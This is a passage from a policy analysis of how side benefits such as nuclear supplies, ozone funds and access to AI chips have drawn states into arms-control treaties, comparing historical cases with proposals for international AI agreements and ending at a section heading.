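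All three states depended on imported nuclear technology, and they ratified mainly because they feared losing supplies they were counting on. The promise in Article IV began to matter once exporters threatened to withhold these supplies from non-parties. O'Mahoney suggests that this may also explain the discouraging statistical results. The states most afraid of a cut-off ratify, so the supplier never carries out its threat, and comparing how much help members and non-members receive misses the effect.

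Washington had picked Italy and Japan because officials thought both were close to a decision, so success with them is little evidence that conditional supply would persuade a determined holdout. Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections, and it needed to hear that the United States really wanted it to ratify. Conditional supply was one of several causes, though the private records make it hard to dismiss.

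### The holdouts, and what happened when one was rewarded

India, Pakistan and Israel each had a security problem that a power reactor could not solve. India had lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons. Pakistan's main concern was India, and Israel had fought repeated wars with its neighbours. All three had also obtained reactors from abroad without joining the treaty.

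Exporters gradually closed that route after 1974. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to make new sales to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if all of the buyer's nuclear facilities were under inspection. By the mid-2000s, India's power reactors were running well below capacity, partly for lack of uranium. India still did not join, because three decades of supply restrictions had not outweighed its reasons for keeping nuclear weapons.

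The United States then decided to lift the restrictions. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and continue its pause in nuclear testing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule in September 2008, and the two governments signed their agreement a month later. India kept its weapons and left eight reactors closed to inspectors, but could now buy foreign fuel.

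Supporters of the deal argued that India would never join as a non-nuclear state, so partial inspection and better export controls were an improvement on continued exclusion. Critics replied that other states had given up nuclear weapons for access that India would now enjoy while keeping them. In terms of the participation condition, the deal raised the outside option of any state that thought it could obtain similar terms. Few could expect to. India was a very large market and a useful partner against China, whereas Washington turned down Pakistan when it asked for a comparable arrangement. (China went on building reactors in Pakistan, and claimed that its contracts predated its membership of the suppliers' group.)

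No party left the NPT in response to the deal. This is weak evidence that the deal did no harm, because leaving would have alarmed a state's neighbours and invited sanctions, even if the state cared little about the fuel. Any damage would be more likely to appear when suppliers ask existing members to accept stricter inspections. The offers to Egypt and Israel in 1974 had a more visible effect because Japan was still deciding whether to join. Rewarding a non-party seems to do the most harm while other important states have yet to join, and nearly all of them would be in that position with an AI agreement.

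### Money and trade in the ozone agreement

The Montreal Protocol limited several chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. It gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in 1988, and Egypt and Kenya followed that year, before anyone had agreed to pay them. China and India stayed out. Both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators, had factories making CFCs, and wanted rich countries to pay for the change to substitutes.

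The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London in June 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost to developing countries of using substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, a provision aimed at China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both governments had made financial help a condition of joining, so the money appears to have been decisive.

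But the trade penalties took effect over the same period. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties from January 1990, and stop exporting CFCs to them from January 1993. The Protocol also provided for restrictions on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out risked losing foreign customers and supplies. Large chemical companies had also begun to switch to substitutes, so a non-party would have been investing in a technology that its competitors were abandoning.

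South Korea and Taiwan help separate these influences because both faced the trade penalty but got no money. South Korea, a growing exporter of electrical goods, joined in February 1992 and agreed not to draw on the Fund. Taiwan could not join, because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the Protocol's controls anyway, largely to protect its exports. The threat to trade was apparently enough for both of them. However, neither was poor, and both depended on exports. India's factories sold mainly to Indian customers, so the money probably mattered more there. There is no clear case of a large producer that received money but faced no trade penalty, so it is impossible to say what the Fund would have achieved alone.

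Unlike nuclear assistance, the Fund's aid did not bring states closer to producing what the agreement restricted. It paid a refrigerator factory to replace its equipment with machines that used other chemicals, which brought the factory no closer to making CFCs. In 1999 it also agreed to pay China about 150 million dollars and India 82 million to close their CFC plants. If India had taken the money and then left, it would have been less able to produce CFCs than before. In the participation condition, this side benefit lowered p, the chance that a prohibited programme would succeed.

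The aid had faults. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to phase them down. Indian manufacturers complained that the foreign owners of substitute technology asked high prices for it or insisted on joint ventures, although the parties had promised in the Protocol to transfer it on fair terms. But these were failures to supply a harmless alternative, and nobody had to worry that generous aid would create another CFC producer.

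### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also offers benefits to its parties and restricts their trade with non-parties. In Article XI, parties promise one another the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and the OPCW offers training and help with chemical safety. Parties may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-parties, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list, which includes some chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. For chemicals on a third list, a non-party buyer must certify how it will use them.

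The clearest sign that these trade rules affected participation comes from the United States. The American chemical industry's association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied for the convention. The Senate approved ratification five days before the treaty took effect. Security arguments mattered too, but the trade rules gave a powerful industry a reason to support the convention, which a training course is unlikely to do in any country.

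The OPCW has 193 member states, according to Wasil and colleagues. Egypt has not joined, citing Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel has signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not ratified it. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack near Damascus. Joining under duress did not secure its compliance. Wasil and colleagues record that Syria went on using chemical weapons and that the OPCW suspended its rights in 2021.

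Some parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention argue that the promise in Article XI has still not been kept. They mainly object to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting states founded in 1985. Its members coordinate export controls on chemicals and equipment, and apply them to other parties to the convention as well as to states outside it. Iran and Cuba, among others, have called these controls discriminatory. The exporters answer that the convention also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they refuse few sales. No state has left the convention over the dispute. A supplier of AI chips could face the same complaint if it kept its export controls on states that had joined an agreement in good faith.

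The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a useful comparison because it offers so little. Its members promise exchanges for peaceful purposes under Article X, but the treaty has no trade ban against non-parties and no inspectors. Its support unit had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues described it, yet they count 187 parties. A likely reason is that membership places very little burden on a government, even one that means to cheat. The Soviet Union was a party from 1975, yet until 1991 it ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people.

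Developing countries have long wanted a proper mechanism to deliver what Article X promises, and several link this to other members' demands for better verification. The United States rejected a draft protocol on verification in 2001. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to return to both subjects. Article X may therefore matter more in bargaining among existing members than as a reason to join the treaty.

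### A bargain still under negotiation

Governments that doubt such promises can insist on enforceable terms before they join, as they are now doing over pandemics. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies used them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a scheme in which manufacturers that use shared flu samples sign contracts to provide benefits in return.

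The Pandemic Agreement would extend that idea to other diseases. WHO member states adopted its main text on 20 May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. States would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026). WHO would distribute these by risk and need. States cannot sign the agreement until they settle the annex.

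The dispute is mainly about when a manufacturer becomes legally bound. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mainly from Africa and a group of developing and emerging economies, proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the start. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU and other industrialised countries objected to applying full obligations to every user from the earliest research, because they feared this would slow research, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when talks resumed in September 2026, almost every regional bloc that spoke called for binding contracts.

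The African states also want to keep control of what they share. Under their model, laboratories in the country of origin or its region would hold the samples and raw data, and outside researchers would get access through a network coordinated by WHO. The EU would build more on existing databases. The African proposal resembles hosted access in that the supplier avoids handing over a copy it could never take back, but here the less advanced states would be the suppliers.

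In May 2026, governments extended the deadline for negotiating the annex by a year. A ninth session ended on 13 November with a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The co-chairs reported significant progress, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists further sessions in January, February and March. As of December 2026, the annex is unfinished and the agreement has no parties. The promise of benefits has so far kept developing countries in the negotiations, but disagreement over how to guarantee those benefits has delayed the treaty by a year and a half.

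### Comparing the cases

The table's last column rates how well the evidence connects the side benefit to the decision to join. The ratings are judgements, and they would be lower for any claim that the benefit was the only cause.

| Case | Benefit offered | Penalty for staying out | Participation | Evidence that the benefit mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, most states | General promise of peaceful technology | Slight at first, stricter supply rules later | Nearly universal | Weak |
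| NPT: Italy, Japan and South Korea | Nuclear fuel, reactors or credit | Threatened loss of the same supplies | Ratified in 1975 and 1976 | Fairly strong |
| NPT: Ukraine | Reactor fuel, money and security assurances | Loss of the package, diplomatic isolation | Joined in 1994 | Fairly strong for the whole package |
| NPT: India, Pakistan and Israel | General promise of peaceful technology | Increasing limits on supply | Never joined | Strong evidence that it was not enough |
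| Montreal Protocol: China and India | Money for substitutes | Trade restrictions | Joined in 1991 and 1992 | Fairly strong for money and trade together |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Training and exchange | Bans on trade in listed chemicals | 193 states | Weak for the benefit, moderate for the trade rules |
| Biological Weapons Convention | General promise of exchange | None | 187 states | Very weak |
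| Pandemic Agreement | Share of vaccines, treatments and tests | Not settled | Not yet open for signature | Too early to judge |

The successful offers were of specific goods that a government needed and expected to lose, or not to get, if it stayed out. This required suppliers to act together. Canada and the United States could put pressure on Italy because it had few other places to buy uranium, and the ozone agreement's members controlled most of the world's trade in CFCs. An offer of AI chips would be less persuasive if a rival supplier sold them without conditions.

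These cases are least informative about low-income states, many of which joined all of these treaties in return for very little. They had no weapons programmes to give up, and the ozone rules gave them years to adjust. A modest offer might also bring them into an AI agreement if its inspections placed little burden on them. For states with more capability, the precedents suggest a harder trade-off. The nuclear goods that gave exporters the most leverage, reactors and fuel, could also bring a recipient closer to a weapon. The Multilateral Fund avoided this problem because a safer product could replace the dangerous one, and it is far from clear that AI has an equivalent.

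## What have proposals for AI agreements offered less advanced states?

Researchers who have drafted agreements on dangerous AI since 2023 have lacked a safe substitute like the one the ozone negotiators had, so they have had to find something else to offer. They disagree about whether less advanced states should receive the products of frontier AI or the means to develop it themselves. Some would keep development with a few companies or a single international body and share finished models, medical discoveries or money. Others would let many countries develop advanced AI under inspection. No government has adopted any of these plans.

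*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considered a joint international developer that would either promote wide access to advanced AI or give a broad coalition control of it. Either aim would spread technology that also has dangerous uses. The paper suggested such a body might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that take part in a governance regime. It also said that access alone might do little for underserved populations, who may lack the education, infrastructure and local companies to make use of a model. A state in that position would put a low value on B in the participation condition, even if the supplier had spent a great deal.

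### Products from a few suppliers

O'Keefe (2024) named his plan, *Chips for Peace*, after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that make three linked commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, to share its benefits widely, and to work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members.

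The benefits would go especially to members in the Global South. Each could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity to run them, training and other capacity-building at home, and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in working out these terms. He notes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's assistance fell short of its aims, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

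Most states could join if they accepted the whole package. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. That threat depends on who makes the chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips. He expects the agreement to weaken seriously if China builds an independent chip industry and does not join.

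O'Keefe describes the benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation and non-proliferation, which roughly corresponds to M in the participation condition. A state that had to abandon a promising national programme would ask for much more compensation. But members could still develop frontier AI if they met the safety standards, so even a capable state might give up fairly little. Development would stay with a few countries mainly because the benefits include little that would help others train their own frontier models.

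*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a stricter plan, in which an international body would do the most advanced AI research while a moratorium stopped it everywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) The consortium could begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as finding a cure for cancer. Signatories would receive the results after safety checks but would not see the internal research. The paper describes economic benefits and greater global safety as strong reasons to join.

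Greater safety is a weak reason to join, because countries that stayed out would benefit from it too. The consortium's discoveries would have to be the main incentive. A cancer treatment is among the safest side benefits to offer, but it would be hard to justify withholding it from patients because their government had not signed. If the consortium gave it to every country, the treatment would no longer be a reason to join.

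Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, discuss four ways to govern AI in states' military sectors: an international monopoly of this kind, a regime they call NPT+, intrusive monitoring of AI development in all countries, and the dominance of whoever gets far enough ahead. They find that NPT+ has the best historical precedent. Under it, states would enforce non-proliferation, and there would be clear norms for how the technology may be used. They point out that the nuclear regime also spread the benefits of nuclear energy, which is presumably the part a less advanced state would bargain over.

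Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This counts against any plan that needs the United States and China to restrain themselves. Monitoring would be less invasive under a monopoly, though states might lose some sovereignty to it. The three think it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible. They see an argument for letting people use advanced AI only through hosted access, but are unsure whether any restriction can last when billions of people use the technology and can carry it on ordinary devices.

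### Trade and chips for states that accept oversight

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an earlier paper by Robert Trager and a different group of colleagues, proposed a more open arrangement. A new international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, for their oversight of civilian AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods from an uncertified country if AI was part of the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. A certified state could have its own AI developers as long as it supervised them properly. Its reward would be ordinary trade, so the scheme would not need a fund or gifts of hardware.

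These trade restrictions would probably work best on exporters, much as the ozone agreement's did on South Korea. A low-income state that sells mainly coffee or copper has less to lose, at least until AI is used to produce almost everything, and customs officers would then find it hard to trace. The state may also lack the regulators it needs to earn a certificate. Unless such states get help training regulators, certification could penalise the countries that pose the least danger.

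*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes using access to advanced AI chips as the main incentive. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, parties could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Compliant states could buy enough chips to train frontier models. A state that broke the rules would lose this right but could regain it by complying again. The agency would also promote research and access to AI, giving it a dual role like the IAEA's.

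This is closer to the conditional fuel supplies that persuaded Italy and Japan than to the vague promise in Article IV. Belfield thinks supplier countries would enforce the condition partly to protect their own rules. If they regulate frontier AI strictly at home, they will not want to equip a "compute haven" that attracts developers with lax rules, as a tax haven attracts companies. The agreement would place little burden on most countries because it would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and no phones, laptops or ordinary servers.

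For a country that has been importing advanced chips freely, however, the agreement would add a restriction. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which he describes as large importers without effective frontier regulation, might resent it. He also foresees smuggling, attempts to build rival chip industries and complaints about hierarchy like those against the NPT. He replies that American export controls already give countries reasons to smuggle chips or build their own industries, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. A state outside those controls might find this less convincing, because it has not lost access.

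To limit the spread of capability, a registry would track each advanced chip, and later chips might verify their location or stop working without regular authorisation. Belfield also suggests an intermediate offer for states that would not be allowed ordinary advanced chips. Suppliers could sell these states chips with slow connections between them, which are hard to combine into a large training cluster.

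### Supervised computing during a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a serious threat to human survival, proposes stopping frontier AI development everywhere. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which could take decades.

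Under the draft, parties would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would have to approve and monitor any that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing models, including some whose training exceeded the limit.

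Scher and colleagues propose encouraging other states to join by offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by a rough calculation, would need about two years of continuous work to reach the agreement's upper limit on computation. Even a fairly small data centre supplied to a new member would therefore have inspectors, who would at first have continuing physical access to the chips.

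If benefits were not enough, the coalition could impose economic sanctions. Non-parties would also face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and a state that tried to build superintelligence could face escalating measures to disrupt the work. Much of the pressure to join would come from S, the penalty for staying out. Scher and colleagues want this pressure because they do not expect a deal between Washington and Beijing to hold on its own. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

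The draft would also have parties prohibit research into more capable general AI, while allowing specialised applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that each year developers have needed only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same capability, so a limit on computing alone would become steadily less effective. A less advanced state would get supervised use of existing technology, but not the older discoveries that the leader keeps sharing in Stafford and Trager's model. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement. Other states with significant power or influence over AI development might join them, but a low-income state would be unlikely to get a seat.

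### Letting other countries catch up

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends the most far-reaching plan for spreading AI development, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They delay superintelligence until 2040, require all AI research to be public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leading developers.

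Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Washington and Beijing would jointly control the supply of new chips and put almost all chips in licensed data centres that both could audit, then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. Other states would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth from AI. The scenario also limits the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones monitored by all participating states.

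Alexander describes the other states as observers with no real vote. He calls the offer "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI. This is hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' warning that the next developer might need only a couple of years. If Alexander is right, frontier states have little reason to offer technology in return for wider membership. Joint control of the chip supply could keep other states from catching up for some time, but Plan A would give them data centres and public research, so their participation would matter more as the plan succeeded.

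The plan is meant to make dangerous AI development visible wherever it happens. By the plan's estimate, the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In Alexander's account of the plan, a secret project using the rest is expected to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures depend on AI development needing enormous amounts of computing power, as it does now.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that public research might produce an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that audits of large data centres would not prevent its use. The commenter would restrict advanced work to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Defenders of the plan replied that the plan would slow progress on algorithms, and that restricting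 publication would make it harder for the public to assess AI's safety. Another participant pointed out that under the commenter's alternative, both governments would still have the dangerous algorithm and could use it in secret.

Public research also gives states no reason to join, since those outside the agreement can read it too. Only the data centres, access and money could be reserved for members.

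*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper hosted by Oxford University, starts from international development and arrives at a similar mixture of sharing and control: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also discusses what states in the "Global Majority", a term for most of the world outside the traditionally dominant Western countries, need before they can benefit. Two of the same researchers, Wiaterek and Snoeij, had earlier described rivalry between the United States and China as a significant influence on how AI's benefits spread, in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025).

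In the Oxford framework, technology transfer and non-proliferation could conflict whenever the technology includes advanced chips or model weights. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) faces the same problem because it calls for controlled cross-border flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications, so that developing countries can skip stages of technological development. Algorithms would be especially hard to control once shared. The paper's precedent is the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. TRIPS requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed members, but it sets no amount, a weakness it shares with Article IV of the NPT.

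### Concentrated power

Limiting AI development to a few projects has strong practical advantages. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, fewer organisations would hold the weights of dangerous models, and a single project would have no rival to race against. In their GovAI study of benefit sharing, Dennis, Manning and colleagues add that redistributing the resources needed for AI development could slow progress at the frontier, delay its benefits and work against the geopolitical aims of the states expected to share. Supporters of a halt would see slower progress as an advantage, unlike a government that hopes to stay ahead.

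Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and Western companies would build frontier AI together. In his own judgement, it ranks above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. He puts it second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. He models it on the American-led F-35 fighter programme, which puts partners in tiers that differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. This could suit Japan or Canada, which are less advanced in AI but have money and expertise to contribute, while a low-income state would remain a customer.

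The AI Futures Project regards this kind of concentration as a disaster even if the technology works as intended. It expects the current race to leave a tiny group, or possibly one person, in control of the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of that group's options would amount to taking over the world. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, a representative of the project called a monopoly or oligopoly over AI terrible and argued for letting other companies and countries catch up. A less advanced state that receives only finished products similarly fears that a supplier with a decisive lead would stop delivering them.

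Mid-sized states could also try to catch up without waiting for permission. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers" to build frontier AI together before they become more dependent on the United States and China. It cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Such a partnership would give its members a better alternative to an agreement, so they would probably demand more for accepting limits. They would also learn more about the risks, which might make them keener on an agreement.

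Plan A would spread development more widely than political control, since Washington and Beijing would still decide which data centres abroad received new chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. An observer state expecting a share of future wealth would need such procedures to know who sets its share and who hears its complaint if payments stop. In the comments on the response, a defender of the plan addressed a separate concern about surveillance, arguing that the danger would be greater under the alternatives, with fewer frontier companies and countries and less public knowledge of how AI systems are trained.

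A halt avoids much of this danger because nobody gets superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse centralised data centres and researcher tracking for authoritarian ends. They consider the present course worse, since it could leave control of the technology with perhaps one to ten people. Their draft agreement would still give the United States and China most of the authority, but over much less powerful systems. The case for spreading development is therefore strongest if frontier AI will advance anyway.

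### Taking the technology and breaking the promise

O'Keefe raises a serious objection to his own plan. A state that receives chips or weights could defect and keep them, undermining the non-proliferation commitment that the benefits were meant to support. A state could also accept the benefits and never enforce the safety rules. He concludes that benefits must strengthen the recipient without becoming dangerous if it defects, and he treats how to design such benefits as an unsolved problem.

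A partial solution is to offer benefits that a state loses when its membership ends. Of the benefits O'Keefe lists, a supplier could withdraw access to hosted models and computing capacity on its own machines, but not training already given or cash already paid. O'Keefe proposes using expert inspections, reviews by other members and national intelligence to catch members that only pretend to comply. Enforcement would also require governments to be willing to expel a useful partner, and the American exemption for India's nuclear programme suggests that they may hesitate.

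Belfield answers that chips go out of date. A company must keep buying new generations to compete at the frontier, so suppliers can punish a state by refusing the next sale. A state must also comply before it can buy any chips, which makes it harder to take them without adopting the rules. But this argument is about staying competitive, and an agreement on dangerous AI also has to stop states from reaching a given level of capability, even years after the leaders. If the computing needed for that capability falls to a third each year, a system that takes 27 data centres to train today would take one in three years. The state in the opening example had its data centre for that long before it left. Its chips would have become less competitive over that time, but it would have needed fewer of them to train a given dangerous system.

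Scher and colleagues would prevent this by stopping research into better algorithms as well as monitoring the hardware. They acknowledge that allowing AI chips leaves a risk of a quick breakout, in which a state openly abandons the agreement and builds a dangerous system before others can stop it. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them could make a breakout take a decade or more. They chose to allow chips to preserve the safe uses of AI, and rely on verification and enforcement to deal with defectors. The stricter version would leave no data centres to offer as a side benefit.

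Under Plan A, a defector would lose supplies and might also face an attack on its data centres. The AI Futures Project recommends a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence that implies participants could destroy one another's data centres if the deal broke down. This threat may be credible between the United States and China, but it is less clear that either would attack a data centre in a third country over a violation whose seriousness experts disputed.

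Alexander's view that other countries cannot do much with AI suggests another reply, that most recipients could not exploit what they took. This is fairly persuasive for a low-income state with one modest data centre, but much less so for the United Arab Emirates or India, the kind of state whose membership frontier states would value most. The argument also fails if a recipient passes the chips to someone more capable.

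### The terms compared

The table covers the proposals with the most developed terms. "Who develops" refers to the most advanced AI that each proposal would allow.

| Proposal | Offer to less advanced states | Condition | Non-parties | Main check on spread | Who develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, Chips for Peace | Model access, computing for running models, training, cash | Regulate frontier AI and support non-proliferation | No frontier chips or software | Benefits that are safe if a state defects | Mostly current leaders |
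| Trager and others, certification | Normal trade, access to chips | Certified national oversight | Import bans, possible chip export bans | Supervision by certified states | Any certified jurisdiction |
| Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, NPT+ | Civilian benefits, on the nuclear precedent | Accept non-proliferation and norms of use | Denial of the restricted technology | State-enforced non-proliferation | States that already have it |
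| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | Right to buy advanced chips | Comply with an international agency's safeguards | No large purchases of advanced chips | Chip registry, audits, refusal of new chips | Any compliant state |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI draft | Security, supervised computing | Accept the halt and inspections | Export controls, sanctions, possible disruption | Monitored chips, limits on training and research | Nobody at the frontier |
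| Adan and colleagues, Oxford framework | Economic gains, technology, capacity-building | Safe use | Depends on the mechanism | Non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities | More countries, within safety limits |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Data centres, AI access, share of wealth | Follow rules set by the United States and China | No licensed chips | Audited data centres, rising limit on capability | Dozens of companies worldwide |

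There seems to be no published estimate of how large these benefits would have to be. O'Keefe says they must be generous enough to attract widespread agreement but gives no figure. Belfield and Scher et al. explain why states would want access to chips or computing, but do not compare its value with what a particular state would give up. *Introducing Plan A* reports a projected dividend for American citizens that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, but gives no percentage for other countries.

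A few proposals name amounts that donors might give. Belfield mentions that the head of France's AI summit called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI, and for a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Neither amount was based on what would persuade a government to accept limits. The Multilateral Fund's payments were easier to calculate, because they covered the additional cost of replacing one chemical with another. For AI, negotiators would have to estimate what a state would lose by giving up systems that nobody has yet built.

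## Did earlier civilian technology aid help states build weapons?

O'Keefe worried that a state could accept AI technology for joining an agreement and then break its promises. Civilian nuclear aid carries the same risk. Governments have exported reactors, fuel and training since the 1950s, usually in return for a promise of peaceful use. Researchers disagree about what the recipients did next, partly because they counted different kinds of aid and partly because a government that requests nuclear technology may already want weapons.

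### The finding that aid spreads the bomb

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that states receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of aid that governments tend to regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is free of proliferation risk, and he developed the argument in a book, *Atomic Assistance* (2012).

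Under the proposed mechanism, physicists and engineers who learn to run a reactor acquire skills that a weapons programme also needs. A government that already employs them can expect a programme to cost less (a lower C in the participation condition) and to be more likely to succeed (a higher p). Aid should matter more to a government under threat, because p multiplies V, the value of success. If a bomb is worth 100 to a government, raising its chance of success by 0.10 makes a programme worth 10 more. If a hostile neighbour makes the bomb worth 300, the same aid makes the programme worth 30 more.

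Other researchers looked at narrower kinds of help. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig studied sensitive assistance, meaning transfers of bomb designs or of the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing are the two ways to get the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, focusing on projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Both studies linked the help to a greater likelihood of proliferation.

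*International Security* published responses to Fuhrmann's article from four scholars, including Kroenig, together with a contribution from Fuhrmann, as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's own research raises the question of whether all civilian aid is dangerous or whether a few sensitive transfers account for most of the danger Fuhrmann found. If a few transfers account for most of it, a supplier could keep training doctors in radiotherapy and refuse only sensitive sales, such as a reprocessing plant.

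### Who asks for aid, and who gets it

A correlation between aid and weapons could arise even if aid had no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 countries have a dangerous neighbour, and a quarter of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. The other 80 never will. Threatened countries are more eager to sign nuclear agreements, so 16 of them get aid, along with 16 of the other 80. Four of the 32 recipients start a weapons programme, or 12.5%. Only one of the 68 countries without aid does so, or about 1.5%. Recipients would therefore be more than eight times as likely as other countries to start a weapons programme.

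Researchers call this a selection effect. They can correct for it here by comparing threatened countries with one another. A quarter of these countries start a weapons programme, whether or not they receive aid. The correction works only for differences that appear in the data. Researchers can count wars and rivalries, but a cabinet's private wish to keep open the option of a bomb may not appear in any available record for decades.

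Sweden was interested in a bomb before it received foreign nuclear help. Its government set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s mainly to produce electricity, but partly to lay the foundations for a weapon, with plutonium as a useful by-product. A data set that recorded Swedish interest in a bomb as coming after foreign help would get the order of events wrong.

Suppliers also choose their customers. In another study of the same 2,000 agreements, Fuhrmann found that states gave civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies and to build ties with their enemies' enemies, and that democracies also gave it to support other democracies. These motives could bias the comparison in opposite directions. An ally protected by a superpower's guarantee has less need of its own bomb, which would make aid look safer than it is. An enemy's enemy has a powerful adversary by definition, and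 so more reason to want a bomb with or without aid, which would make aid look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers may also refuse the states they trust least, so that the cases in which aid would have done the most harm never occur.

### Power stations and weapons programmes

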